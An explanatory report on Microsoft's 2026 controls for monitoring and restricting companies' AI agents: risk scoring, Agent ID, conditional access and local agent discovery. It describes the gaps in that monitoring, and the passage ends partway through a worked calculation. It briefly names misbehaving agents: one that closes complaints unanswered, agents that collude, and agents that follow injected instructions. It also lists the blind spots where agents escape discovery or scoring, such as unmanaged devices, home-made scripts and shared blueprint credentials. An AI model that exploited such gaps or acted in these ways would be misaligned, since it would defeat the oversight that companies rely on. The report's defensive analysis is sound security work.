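# Microsoft's Dynamic Agent Risk scoring and risk-adaptive permissions for AI agents

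## What Microsoft announced and what is available

On 19 October 2026 Microsoft announced security controls for companies' AI agents. An AI agent is software built on a language model that uses tools and takes actions, such as reading files, sending messages or changing records, with or without a person directing each step. The controls find the agents in an organisation, continuously score the risk each one poses, and restrict what an agent may do as its score rises. An agent whose behaviour starts to look wrong might still be allowed to read documents but not to change them. If its score keeps rising, the agent may need a person's approval before important actions, and at the highest scores the system isolates or stops it.

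The announcement had five main parts. Dynamic Agent Risk is a score of how risky an agent is. Dynamic Conditional Access rules tighten an agent's access when its score rises. Dynamic Permissions gives an agent access for a single task and removes it when the task ends. Guardian Agents are AI agents that supervise other agents. The fifth part is a longer list of agents that Microsoft can find on employees' own computers, and it was the only part clearly available to customers on the day of the announcement.

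### The products underneath

All five parts sit inside products that Microsoft already sells, and the announcement makes little sense without them.

Agent 365 is Microsoft's registry and management console for an organisation's agents. It records what each agent is, where it was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. It includes agents from Microsoft's own platforms and from others, such as Salesforce and Amazon Bedrock. *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since the May launch, though this count may include agents that are not in use.

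Microsoft Entra is the company's identity service. When a person or an agent requests access to a mailbox or database, Entra issues an access token, a short-lived digital pass that identifies the requester, the resource and the permissions. An agent can have its own Entra identity, called an Agent ID, separate from that of the employee who uses it. Entra also includes Conditional Access, a set of rules that allow, limit or block access based on conditions such as risk. The new system applies most of its restrictions through Conditional Access.

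Much of the evidence comes from two other product families, Microsoft Defender and Microsoft Purview. Defender detects and responds to security threats on computers and in cloud services. Purview classifies data and detects its misuse, so an agent opening a payroll file is treated differently from one opening a canteen menu.

Perception, the newest of the group, is a system of AI agents that do security work. *What's new with Microsoft Perception at Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) divides them into red agents, which look for ways to break in; blue agents, which investigate attacks; and green agents, which coordinate repairs. Microsoft gives the speed of attacks as its reason for using agents. A phishing campaign a year earlier took about fourteen days, while a recent comparable one took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. The Guardian Agents announced in October are part of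 Perception.

An agent that checks expense claims shows how Microsoft intends the pieces to fit together. *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) uses this example for a narrower point. Agent 365 lists the agent and its owner, and Entra issues the tokens that let the agent read the claims. If the agent starts opening payroll files, Defender and Purview can supply evidence of that, the agent's risk score rises, and a rule in Entra removes part of its access while a Guardian Agent investigates.

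### Why Microsoft calls agents insiders

Microsoft published two posts on 19 October. *Securing the agentic insider*, by Hayete Gallot, executive vice president of Microsoft Security, makes the general argument. Nadim Abdo, corporate vice president for identity and network access, wrote the longer post, which describes the controls. In corporate security, an "insider" is someone who already has legitimate access to a company's systems, usually an employee or contractor, and can therefore do damage without breaking in.

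Gallot says that at most companies, agents often have more access than they need and their number is growing fast. Riley's *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports Gallot's further claim that developers build frontier models, the most capable language models of the day, to pursue results, and that some will reach a goal in ways nobody intended, including by colluding with other agents. Gallot concludes, according to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), that companies cannot trust frontier models, whoever builds them, and should manage agents as insiders. That includes Microsoft, whose discovery tools look for GitHub Copilot, which comes from a Microsoft subsidiary, as well as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

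In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026), Abdo does not claim that agents are "inherently malicious." The concern is how they pursue their goals. An agent told to clear a backlog of customer complaints might, for instance, close them all unanswered, which satisfies the instruction but defeats its purpose. Microsoft says the score rises when an agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended, so nobody has to determine whether the agent meant harm.

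Nine days earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had published an essay urging companies to treat models as insider risks and to keep safeguards outside the model. The most trustworthy system, he wrote, will be "the one that enables us to ..." Microsoft Execution Container, part of the October announcement, follows this principle. It is a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which an agent can run. The monitoring runs outside the sandbox, where, according to Riley, a compromised agent cannot switch it off.

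Ordinary failures are enough reason to give AI agents limited permissions, even if one doubts that today's agents collude. In Microsoft's *Plan your Ignite agenda* (2026), Yina Arenas bases the case on the risks that agents can make mistakes and that outsiders can manipulate or compromise them, all at machine speed. These risks alone give a company reason to assign each agent an identity and monitor what it does.

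The comparison with employees is imperfect because employees mostly go wrong one at a time and for their own reasons, while a company may run a thousand agents on the same model. A fault in that model, or a trick that works on it, could affect all of them at once. A programme that judges each agent by its own record, as a company judges staff, may not suit that risk. Microsoft also sells both agents and the tools to restrain them, so it has a commercial interest in the risk being seen as serious but manageable.

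### From Agent 365 to Ignite 2026

The controls arrived about a year after the registry they depend on. Two of the dates below fall during Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference for business customers.

- **18 November 2025:** Microsoft presented Agent 365 at Ignite as a new platform, with Agent ID as a central component, according to The Letter Two's *Microsoft Adds Entra Agent ID to Agent 365* (2025).
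- **1 May 2026:** Agent 365 went on general sale.
- **27 July 2026:** Microsoft introduced Perception, then called Project Perception. A public preview opened in August, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), a summary of reporting by Dark Reading.
- **19 October 2026:** Gallot and Abdo announced the new controls.
- **17–20 November 2026:** At Ignite, in San Francisco and online, Microsoft moved Dynamic Agent Risk to preview and made Perception generally available.

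### What customers can use

Microsoft releases features in stages. In a private preview, only customers selected by Microsoft can try a feature. An ordinary preview is usually open to any customer with the right licence, though Microsoft may still change the feature substantially. General availability means Microsoft considers the feature finished and supports it for everyday use.

Microsoft's October posts gave no release status for the risk controls. According to Digital Matters, Bishop (2026) reported for GeekWire, in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, that the controls were in private preview, with broader availability planned for Ignite. Ignite is now over, and only part of that plan has visibly been carried out.

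| Part | What it does | October 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Agent Risk | Keeps a current view of the risk each agent poses | Announced without a date; reportedly in private preview | Preview since 17 November |
| Dynamic Conditional Access | Tightens an agent's access as its risk rises | Announced without a date; reportedly in private preview | Unclear |
| Dynamic Permissions | Gives access for one task and a limited time | Announced without a date; reportedly in private preview | Preview page in Entra since 17 November, with narrow coverage |
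| Guardian Agents | Investigate changes in risk and contain other agents | Announced without a date | Unclear, though Perception itself is generally available |
| Local agent discovery | Finds agents on employees' computers | Live on Windows for 60 types of agent; macOS in preview | Live on Windows, with growth to 65 types announced; macOS last reported in preview |

Dynamic Agent Risk has the clearest status. Since 17 November, customers in the preview have been able to see each agent's risk in a single view from the Microsoft 365 admin centre, Defender, Entra or Purview. The score doesn't restrict an agent by itself. Either a person has to act on it or it has to trigger a rule, and Dynamic Conditional Access handles those rules.

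Microsoft listed the risk view, marked "preview", among its five Ignite highlights for Agent 365, but did not mention Dynamic Conditional Access there by name. In another, similar highlight, Microsoft promised identity and risk controls that restrict a risky agent on an employee's computer without restricting the employee's own access. This could be Dynamic Conditional Access described without its name, or a narrower feature.

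Microsoft's summary of its Ignite 2025 announcements already listed Conditional Access policies for agents as a feature of Agent ID. A company can therefore have Conditional Access for its agents without the graduated responses that Microsoft announced in October, and a salesperson who offers "Conditional Access for agents" may mean either. Microsoft (2026), in *AI is changing access*, introduced two related features in preview at this year's Ignite. Conditional Access policy plans let an administrator write a policy once and apply it wherever it is relevant, and they include templates for AI agents. The other feature extends Privileged Identity Management, Entra's older system for granting powerful roles for a limited time, to agents. Both are useful to a company that wants to restrict its agents, but neither was part of the October announcement.

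Dynamic Permissions had reached customers in some form by the morning of 17 November, when Bradley, a technical architect who specialises in Entra, found a page marked "Preview" in the Entra administration site. The page offered less than Microsoft had described four weeks before. It was mainly for discovering which permissions agents hold and investigating excessive ones in supported business applications. Bradley noted that the page alone does not demonstrate the whole process, in which an agent begins with little or no authority and receives access for an approved task. In a first test, many resource types were unsupported, and some applications returned only the message "Unable to check". Bradley expected hardly anyone to adopt the feature in that state. This was one person's test on the day the feature appeared, so coverage may well have improved since.

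Perception is a collection of agents that Microsoft is releasing at different times. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) listed four blue team agents and the Recon Agent as generally available, with integrations and vulnerability shielding still in preview. Microsoft had presented the Guardian Agents as a new team in October, so Perception's general availability does not by itself mean that customers can use them.

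On 3 December, Microsoft (2026) described the public preview of the newest addition to Perception, an Identity Risk Reduction Agent, in *What's new in Microsoft Entra*. The agent looks for weaknesses in how users sign in and recommends policies to fix them. It protects people's accounts from attackers but does not supervise other AI agents, so it does not fill the gap either.

Local agent discovery was the most mature part from the start. In October it recognised 60 types of agent on Windows machines, up from 25, and by late November Microsoft was giving the figure as 65. Companies can also restrict unapproved agents through the execution containers and Intune, Microsoft's device-management service.

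Microsoft has sometimes implied that features were available before they were. On 12 November, Arenas wrote that customers "can now build on their existing investment in Microsoft 365 E7" to contain what their agents do and adapt protections as risks change, but Dynamic Agent Risk did not enter preview until five days later.

### Licences and prices

Microsoft sells the controls mainly through Microsoft 365 E7, its most comprehensive subscription for large organisations. Microsoft says E7 includes Agent 365, the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, the Entra Suite and Microsoft 365 E5. E5 is the older top-tier subscription and includes many of the advanced security features. Digital Matters gives the price of E7 as $99 per user per month.

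A cheaper option than E7 is to buy Agent 365 as an add-on and pair it with Defender for Endpoint Plan 2, the version of Defender that protects individual computers. Agent 365 alone reportedly costs $15 per user per month. For a company with 1,000 licensed users, E7 would cost about $1.19 million a year at its reported price, compared with $180,000 for Agent 365 before the cost of Defender. E7 also replaces the company's office software and adds Copilot, so the two prices are not directly comparable. A company that already pays for E5 has Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 and would need to add only Agent 365, a much smaller change than moving to E7.

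Digital Matters, writing for nonprofits, expected that most small nonprofits would not have the risk controls this year. Small organisations do get the basic agent registry with Microsoft 365 Business plans, so they can list their agents even if they cannot score them.

Licensing for Dynamic Permissions and Guardian Agents remains unsettled. Bradley thought Dynamic Permissions would need an Entra ID Governance licence or, more tentatively, Agent 365, but this is an informed guess about a preview, not a published term. Abdo's post places the new capabilities, including Guardian Agents, in "Microsoft 365 E7 and Project Perception", whereas *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the whole set as an extension of Project Perception. Perception is not among the four components Microsoft lists for E7, so buyers who want Guardian Agents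 should ask whether the $99 covers them.

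## Finding agents and giving each one an identity

Before a company can score the risk of its agents, it needs a list of them and a separate identity for each one. Suppose an agent that checks expense claims uses the login of the finance clerk who set it up. If the agent starts opening payroll files, the activity appears under the clerk's name and the clerk looks suspicious. The security team can suspend the login, but that also stops the clerk from working, and nobody can tell afterwards which of the two opened which files. An agent that nobody has found is even harder to score, because there is no record to attach a score to.

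Microsoft released the first preview of Agent ID in May 2025 and learned from it that few organisations knew how many agents they had. In CRN's *Microsoft's Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026), Jakkal, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Security, explains why agents also need identities early. If one employee shares an agent with another, the agent might carry over the first employee's permissions, which the second employee may not be entitled to use. Jakkal adds that the problem becomes more complicated once agents start creating other agents.

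### Three routes into the registry

Agents built on Microsoft's own platforms enter the registry most easily. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365*, the registry collects them from SharePoint, from Copilot Studio, where office staff can build agents with little or no code, and from Foundry, a platform for professional developers. It also includes ready-made agents such as Researcher and the agents inside Word and PowerPoint. Microsoft says nobody has to register Foundry agents by hand, though not every type of Foundry agent supports every Agent 365 feature. One kind, which Microsoft calls an autopilot, works autonomously on a user's behalf and enters the registry only after an administrator approves it. Copilot Studio agents are listed as supported once their makers have published them to Microsoft 365 or Teams, so an unpublished agent that its maker is still testing, perhaps on real files,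 may not appear.

An administrator sets up a connection once to bring in agents from another company's platform. The administrator chooses what to connect, grants access and checks that the connection works. Agent 365 then copies the platform's agents into the registry without changing their code. Microsoft opened a public preview in May for Amazon's and Google's platforms, and by June the feature also covered Salesforce's Agentforce and Databricks Genie. At that time, Microsoft's instructions required administrators to start each sync manually, so an agent created after one sync would not appear in the registry until the next. Microsoft promised scheduled syncs in a later release.

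At Ignite, Microsoft announced that connected agents would also receive an Agent ID automatically. The change covers eleven platforms, including Snowflake, SAP, OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, and Microsoft expects to complete it in December. Once an agent has an Agent ID, a security team can assess its identity risk, apply the Conditional Access rules that the platform supports and revoke its access. These controls may not cover everything the agent does. For example, a Salesforce agent might read customer records inside Salesforce using Salesforce's own permissions, so Entra would have no token to withhold.

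A company that controls an outside agent's code can connect it more fully by building in Microsoft's software development kit, a set of ready-made components. The kit gives the agent an identity, activity records and governed access to Microsoft 365 data. Adding it requires programming, but an administrator can set up the sync alone.

Local agents run on employees' computers, with no platform that can supply a list of them. Microsoft says Claude Code on a laptop runs as an ordinary process, so it looks like any other program to most security tools. Defender finds local agents by observing their activity. According to Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026), Defender then records each agent's name, version and maker, the process it runs in, the device and the user's account. It also lists the MCP servers in the agent's settings. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for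 connecting agents to tools and data. Each server extends what an agent can reach, so a coding agent connected to the customer database deserves more attention than the same agent without that connection.

Agent 365 combines Defender's findings with evidence from Intune and Entra. Intune can show how and where a discovered agent is installed. According to Nair's *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (2026), administrators can also see which addresses an agent contacts and how data moves if the company routes its internet traffic through Entra's network service. In the admin centre, an administrator can open the entry for Claude Code, see which computers it runs on, and view the tools connected to it on each one.

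Discovery grew quickly from one agent, OpenClaw, in May to more than 20 types in June, and Microsoft gave the total as 60 on 19 October. On 29 October, Microsoft declared discovery generally available on both Windows and macOS and gave the total as "more than 50 supported agents and MCP servers". Nair's guide in late November put the number of local agents in the admin centre at 40. The totals may differ partly because Defender and the admin centre have separate lists. A buyer will learn more by checking whether the agents its staff use are covered than by comparing totals.

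The admin centre could detect all 23 local agents that Nair lists individually but could block only seven of them: Gemini CLI and six extensions for the code editor VS Code. The 16 it could not block included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Microsoft's own Scout.

Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) describes a blunter option. An administrator can add an unwanted application to a restricted list. If Intune finds the application on a computer, it marks the whole computer as violating company policy, and Conditional Access can then block that computer from company resources, even while the agent is idle. The rule applies to installed applications, not agents, so the employee loses access along with the software.

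### How an Agent ID is built

Entra already had service principals and user accounts, but Microsoft recommends neither for agents. A service principal is an account designed for software that does the same predictable thing each time. No one has to take responsibility for it, and its audit entries don't mark it as an agent. Ordinary user accounts are meant for people.

An Agent ID is made up of several linked records, which determine how much damage one stolen credential can do.

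- **Blueprint:** a template for agents of one kind. It holds the credentials that prove an agent's identity to Entra, along with permissions and policies that apply to every agent made from it.
- **Blueprint principal:** the local record that Entra creates when an organisation adds a blueprint to its own directory. It creates the agent identities, and it is the name that audit logs show when the blueprint does something.
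- **Agent identity:** the account of one particular agent. It can have permissions of its own in addition to those it gets from the blueprint.
- **Agent's user account:** an optional second account for systems that accept only users. An agent that needs a mailbox or a place in a Teams conversation may require one.

A company that runs its expense agent separately in Britain, France and Spain could make one blueprint and three agent identities. When the French agent needs to read a claim, its software uses the blueprint's credential to request a token from Entra, and Entra issues one for the French agent's identity. The agent presents that token to the system that stores the claims. The agent identity never has a password or key of its own.

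According to RebelAdmin, a blog for Entra administrators, each of the three agents would have its own sign-in logs and activity history, and an administrator could suspend the French agent alone. If the three shared an account, their activity would appear in one record, and normal activity from two could obscure misbehaviour by the third.

Somebody has to create the optional user account deliberately, and each agent identity can have at most one. Nobody can change the link between the two once Entra has made it, so an administrator cannot move the account to another agent and leave the old activity under the wrong name. The account has no password and cannot hold privileged administrator roles, according to Bertram (2026) in *Entra Agent IDs*.

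These records also list an owner and a sponsor. The owner is the technical administrator who manages the agent's settings, and the sponsor is the person accountable for the agent. In a small team, one employee could hold both roles, but they involve different decisions. If the French expense agent's risk score jumps, the owner can find out what changed in its configuration. The sponsor should know whether finance still needs the agent and can close the month without it.

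### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent with an Agent ID can get access in three ways, and which one it uses may determine whether it is harmless or dangerous.

An agent can act on behalf of a user. One of Microsoft's examples is an agent that helps employees organise their inboxes. The agent uses the employee's permissions, so it should not be able to open a mailbox that the employee cannot open. The same agent can therefore reach very little when a junior clerk uses it, but may be able to reach the whole payroll when the finance director does.

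An agent can also act as itself, using permissions that an administrator has given to its agent identity. Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts support tickets on its own. Nobody has to be logged in, and the company can limit the permissions, perhaps to one ticket queue. But the agent keeps the same permissions when a less senior person makes the request. If the ticket agent can read every customer's file, anyone who can persuade it to answer questions may be able to read those files through it.

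The third way is through the agent's own user account. The agent then appears in email and Teams channels like a colleague, with its own address and messages. Microsoft recommends adding this account only when the agent must use a system that requires one.

Software reads and changes Microsoft 365 data through Microsoft Graph, which has its own activity log. According to Microsoft, this log does not distinguish agents from other applications and users. An agent acting as itself appears as an application, while an agent using its own user account appears as a user. A company whose alerts rely only on the Graph log would therefore mistake some agents for human users. To identify the agents, an investigator has to match the log's entries with Entra's sign-in logs.

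There is less evidence about agents that act on behalf of someone. *Microsoft Agent 365 GA*, from the news site AI Tool Briefing, reports that audit logs name both the agent and the user, in the form "X agent acting on behalf of Y user". An investigator would want both names, but a buyer should confirm in a test that the logs include them. *What Microsoft Agent 365 Actually Does For Custom Agents (Claude)*, from the consultancy eGroup, says that Teams creates the link between user and agent when someone installs the agent there, but a developer has to configure it for an agent that employees reach through a company's own website or app. Without that configuration, the record shows what the agent did but not which user it acted for.

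| How the agent gets access | Whose permissions apply | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a user | The user's | Agent and user together, as AI Tool Briefing reports |
| As itself | The agent identity's | An application in the Graph log; the sign-in log identifies it as an agent |
| Through its own user account | That account's | A user in the Graph log; the sign-in log identifies it as an agent |
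| With an employee's login and no Agent ID | The employee's | The employee |

Many local agents work as described in the last row of the table, which is not one of Microsoft's recommended patterns. According to Microsoft's documentation, they run with the user's permissions and can reach files, tools and services on the device. Defender may still be able to tell the agent from its user, because it can detect which process on the computer opened a file. A cloud service that receives only the employee's login lacks that information. The controls that Microsoft promised at Ignite, which would restrict a risky local agent without changing the employee's access, will have to distinguish between the two there as well.

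### What 50 million registrations show

Microsoft reports more than 50 million registered agents, which is good evidence that customers are using the registry on a large scale. Reviewing every one manually looks hopeless. The figure is much weaker evidence of how many agents companies can control.

Microsoft defines an agent broadly, as any AI-powered entity that can carry out tasks "autonomously or semi-autonomously" using instructions, context, knowledge sources and tools. An assistant that answers questions from the holiday policy and an agent that changes suppliers' bank details could both qualify, and each would count as one agent in the total.

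For local agents, Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. An employee who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop has one agent in Defender's inventory. An employee who has both Claude Code and Codex on a laptop and a desktop has four, even if two haven't run for weeks. If the 50 million figure includes local agents, it partly reflects how many computers people have.

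Registration doesn't guarantee an identity either. Microsoft says the Entra administration site lists agents that have an Agent ID, while the full inventory in Agent 365 also includes those without one. The total does not show how many agents fall into each group or how many are sending activity data.

No one knows how many agents are outside the registry, so a company can count its registered agents but can't tell what share of all its agents they make up. Jakkal cites a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1.3 billion agents by 2028, but also calls it theoretical.

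### Where agents slip through

No discovery system can be guaranteed to find every agent. Jakkal told CRN that once a company turns on the registry, "you can see all of the agents in your environment", but Microsoft's own documentation refers to "supported" agents throughout.

Agents of an unfamiliar type are the most obvious gap. An employee can write a short script that sends work to a language model and runs whatever commands come back. The script would do everything an agent does, but it might match nothing on Defender's list. Intune offers limited help because its application inventory covers only Windows Store apps and conventional desktop programs that register themselves with Windows. It leaves out editor extensions, standalone program files and packages from npm, a service through which developers share code. Developers often install agents in these forms. Defender recognises several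 editor extensions by name, so the two products cover some of each other's gaps, but both could miss a new or home-made agent.

Microsoft's tools can miss agents on computers that the company does not manage. Defender covers only devices that the company has connected to it, and the admin centre shows local agents only on Windows machines enrolled in Intune. A contractor's laptop may meet neither condition. *Securing AI agents*, by the Microsoft partner Reply, lists personal devices and agents inside online business software as blind spots. Microsoft's Edge for Business browser can enforce some rules on a personal device if the employee signs in with a work account. The gap matters because unapproved use is common. In figures Jakkal gave CRN, 29 per cent of organisations surveyed said their employees were using unsanctioned AI tools.

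Other agents are in the registry but send little evidence. Microsoft lists "registered" and "observable" as separate capabilities for partner agents. The security firm LevelBlue says that registration adds an agent to the inventory but produces no activity data by itself. eGroup found that a custom agent's activity view stays empty until the agent's interactions pass through code that reports them. Only some connected platforms report what an agent was asked, which tools it called and whether it succeeded. A record with little activity can therefore mean that an agent is behaving well or that nobody is receiving reports about it, and comparing agents' scores requires knowing which is true.

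Old entries can also go missing. When Microsoft moved the registry to a new interface, it told customers who had used the earlier one to register their agents again by 15 June 2026 (*Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365*). A company that missed the notice should check that those agents are still listed.

When a known agent uses shared credentials, its activity is visible but recorded under the wrong name. Organizations can fix this by giving each agent its own identity and preventing it from using an employee's login or another program's account. This is easier for a new agent than for one that has run under a manager's login for a year, because nobody may remember what the older agent needs.

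Agent ID brings back some of the shared-credential problem at the blueprint level. Agent identities have no credentials of their own, so anyone who obtains a blueprint's credential can pose as any agent made from that blueprint. In the expense example, a thief could use all three identities, so separate risk scores would offer little protection. Microsoft explains that agents also inherit the permissions an administrator grants to their blueprint. A permission added to solve a problem in Spain would therefore also apply to the agents for Britain and France. Bertram says one blueprint principal can create up to 250 agent identities, so a careless grant could affect many more than three.

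Microsoft limits the damage by letting a blueprint do little in the company's directory beyond creating and deleting agent identities. However, an administrator can stop it from creating them only by disabling or removing the blueprint principal. For connections to outside platforms, Microsoft now offers a method in which the two systems verify each other without a stored password or key, so there is no long-lived credential to steal.

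Customers have to do the rest. Bertram recommends a separate blueprint for each group of agents that a company trusts equally, so that an agent answering questions about the canteen never shares a credential with one that handles payroll. Companies should also remove long-lived credentials from blueprints, restrict who can edit them, and collect the logs in one place before an incident occurs.

Bertram advises naming a sponsor for every agent and having each sponsorship expire, so that somebody has to confirm periodically that the agent is still needed. In early November, the Entra feature that automates this was in preview and not recommended for production use. Until it is ready, companies have to track sponsors by hand, including those who have changed jobs.

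## How an agent's risk is scored

Once an agent has its own identity, Microsoft can attach evidence to that identity. Dynamic Agent Risk uses six kinds of evidence, which Digital Matters lists as identity, data, endpoint, cloud, network and runtime signals. An endpoint is a device such as an employee's laptop. Runtime signals come from the agent's activity while it works, such as the prompts it receives and the tools it calls.

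Microsoft names these six kinds in its announcements but doesn't list the individual signals there, so the examples below are illustrations based on the agent that checks expense claims.

| Kind of signal | What the agent could do | What the agent is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | It has permission to read every finance mailbox | It starts requesting tokens for the payroll system |
| Data | Its folders include files labelled confidential | It opens 400 salary records in ten minutes |
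| Endpoint | It runs on a laptop whose user has administrator rights | It starts a command-line program it has never used before |
| Cloud | The service that hosts it accepts connections from the open internet | It copies a database into a new storage account |
| Network | It may contact any address on the internet | It sends a large file to an unfamiliar site |
| Runtime | It can call a payment tool without anyone's approval | It follows an instruction hidden in an invoice |

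The hidden instruction in the invoice is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes.

An agent's standing exposure, meaning what it could do, usually changes only when an administrator changes a setting, while its behaviour can change within seconds. Exposure and behaviour call for different responses, and a single score that combines them can hide which one is high. For example, it could give 60 out of 100 both to an agent that can pay suppliers and has behaved perfectly for a year, and to an agent that can read only the canteen menu but is plainly following an attacker's instructions. The payment agent may need fewer permissions, whereas somebody should stop the canteen agent and find out how the attacker reached it.

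Microsoft's description focuses mainly on behaviour. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents*, the system calculates the risk of what an agent is attempting at a given moment. But the score also has to account for exposure somehow, because the same odd action matters more in an agent that can move money. For human users, Microsoft's Defender portal shows "blast radius", the damage a compromised account could do, as context beside the person's risk. Showing exposure separately for agents too would make the new score much easier to act on.

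### The scores that came before

Microsoft rated agents' risk in Entra, Purview and Defender before it announced the combined view. Each product monitors a different part of an agent's work, and some respond faster than others.

Entra ID Protection looks for signs that someone has stolen or misused an identity. Microsoft says it does this automatically for agents that use Agent ID, so an agent running on an employee's login is not covered. It relies mostly on sign-in data. When the agent version entered preview in November 2025, the signs it looked for included requests for resources the agent did not normally use, a sudden jump in sign-ins, failed attempts to access resources without permission, and a sign-in on behalf of a user Entra had already flagged as risky. The results appear in a report on risky agents, and administrators can use an agent's risk level as a condition in a Conditional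 Access rule. According to AdminDroid, a vendor of administration tools, a company without Microsoft 365 E5 or E7 needs both Agent 365 and an Entra ID P2 licence to use these features.

Some of these detections cannot be instant. Entra can detect a jump in sign-ins only after several sign-ins, and an unfamiliar resource only by comparing it with the agent's history. In the version for people, Entra makes some detections during the sign-in and others afterwards, and the later ones can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports. An agent could copy many files in that time. Even instant detection would be limited by the sign-in evidence, because Entra has better information about the request for a token than about what the agent then does with it. If the expense agent has permission to read claims, the sign-in evidence may look much the same whether it opens four claims or 40,000.

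Purview is better able to detect the 40,000. Its Insider Risk Management tool, originally for employees, tracks what an agent does with data. Microsoft (2026) explained the method in reply to a question at an online event in May. The tool compares an agent's responses, data access and sharing with a baseline of normal activity and with indicators, which are kinds of activity the company has chosen to count, such as sharing confidential files. It then combines the signals into a risk score and a risk level. A customer immediately asked whether any documentation explained this in detail.

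Microsoft's training module *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* has since provided some of the detail. The template for risky AI use detects prompt injection attacks on an agent, sensitive information in the prompts people send it, and sensitive or protected material in its answers. Purview starts scoring an agent's activity against the chosen indicators after a trigger event, such as the agent sending data out of the company. This suits the leaks the tool was built to catch, but it may be a poor fit for other kinds of damage. An expense agent that changed suppliers' bank details would not send data out of the company, so Purview might never start scoring it unless another trigger applied.

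Purview is also the slowest of the three by design, because it looks for patterns over time. A separate tool, communication compliance, examines individual conversations for threats, harassment or the sharing of sensitive information. An administrator has to choose which AI applications it covers and what percentage of its findings people will review.

Coverage depends on how the agent was built. In December 2025, Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025) said that Purview would automatically apply a Risky Agents policy to every agent hosted on Copilot Studio or Foundry. The policy raises an alert when an agent's activity exceeds set thresholds, and a company can adjust the thresholds or delete the policy. For other agents, the training module tells administrators to add each one to a policy, because agents do not inherit coverage from broader policies. Without that step,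 an agent that leaks data "generates no risk signal", according to Microsoft.

Each company sets its own thresholds and indicators, so "high" risk at one company may not mean the same at another. Baselines are also less useful for a new agent, which has no history to compare with, and for an agent that was misconfigured on its first day, because its history makes the misconfigured behaviour look normal. Microsoft's product roadmap entry *Insider risk management for agents* gave July 2026 as the general release date for indicators and a risk score built for agents. These may help with some of the problems, since a rate of file access that would be alarming for an employee can be routine for software.

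Defender supplies two kinds of evidence, which match the columns of the table above. Its posture findings concern exposure, such as an agent that has more permissions than it needs or one that strangers can reach from the internet. These findings come from scans of a company's configuration, so a delay of hours or days does little harm. Defender's runtime alerts concern behaviour, such as an apparent prompt injection or an attempt to extract passwords.

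Runtime checks can be very quick. When Microsoft previewed one for Copilot Studio agents in September 2025, the agent sent its planned action to Defender before calling a tool, waited up to one second for an answer, and went ahead if none came. A check like this can prevent a bad payment, which Purview's analysis after the event cannot do. But one second leaves little time to analyze the agent's whole history, so the check has to rely mainly on the information available at that moment or on a score that another system has already calculated.

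### What Microsoft has disclosed about the combined score

Microsoft does not appear to have published a formula for Dynamic Agent Risk, and Riley's report of the October launch gives no scale for the score. Customers considering the preview therefore have no public account of how many risk levels there are, how much each kind of signal counts, how long an alert affects the score, or what happens when an administrator dismisses one. It is also unclear whether the view combines the finished scores from Entra, Purview and Defender or uses the alerts behind them.

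The closest thing to a published method scores the risk of human users. In June, Microsoft (2026) documented a feature called unified risk signals, which collects alerts about a user from Entra, Defender and Purview, aligns them by time, and combines them into one risk level. Each alert has a severity and a confidence level. A single weak alert remains weak, but several together can now raise a user to high risk. The older system required at least one serious alert to do this.

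The combined risk is higher when alerts cover several stages of an attack (such as looking around, stealing a password and moving to another machine), are of many different types, occur close together in time, or come from different products. In one of Microsoft's examples, Entra detects an unusual access token and Defender detects a suspicious application. Either alert alone would leave the user at medium risk, but together they produce a high rating.

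Microsoft may well use something similar for agents, but it would first need to change the four factors, which describe an intruder working through a company's network. An agent that has misunderstood its goal doesn't need to steal a password, because it already has access. It might do all its damage in what the method would count as a single stage.

Alerts occurring close together are also a doubtful guide to an agent's risk. A clerk might take a few dozen actions in an hour, so three odd ones within five minutes are notable. An agent could take thousands, so three alerts within five minutes might reflect only a heavy workload.

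The version for people lets an administrator see why a user's risk level changed. A timeline shows when the user went from medium to high, and links lead to the alerts responsible and the products that raised them. Defender also shows an overall score from 0 to 100. For agents, Lagonsin reports that the system leaves a record that security staff can review later to understand why a risk arose. That would be useful, but a record of an agent's actions may not explain its score. If the expense agent's risk rises on the last day of the month, its owner needs to know whether the cause was payroll access, a spike in sign-ins or a risky colleague who used it.

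In the version for people, the score falls automatically after someone deals with an attack, because new alerts stop and existing ones lose weight. Dismissing a user's risk does not keep it down if alerts keep coming from a linked account, and for linked Entra accounts the system uses the highest risk level among them. An agent identity and its optional user account belong to the same agent, so it would make sense for a risk found in one to affect the other. It is harder to decide whether risk should spread between three agents made from the same blueprint. A stolen blueprint credential endangers all of them, but a confused instruction to the French agent is little evidence of risk in the British one.

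A risk score that falls with time is also less reassuring for an agent than for a person. An expense agent that works only at month-end would be idle for weeks after a suspicious run, so its score could return to low before it had done anything else, and the same fault would still be there when it next ran. For such agents, it might be better to count completed tasks instead of days, or to keep the score up until somebody has checked what went wrong.

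### Why the method of combination matters

A small calculation shows how much depends on the missing formula. It is an illustration, not Microsoft's method.

Suppose 0.5 per cent of a company's agents are compromised at any time. With no other information about an agent, the odds that it is compromised are 1 to 199. Entra then raises a type of alert that is 20 times as likely to come from a compromised agent as from a healthy one. This raises the odds twentyfold to 20 to 199, a probability of about 9 per cent. Purview then raises an alert that is also 20 times as likely to come from a compromised agent.

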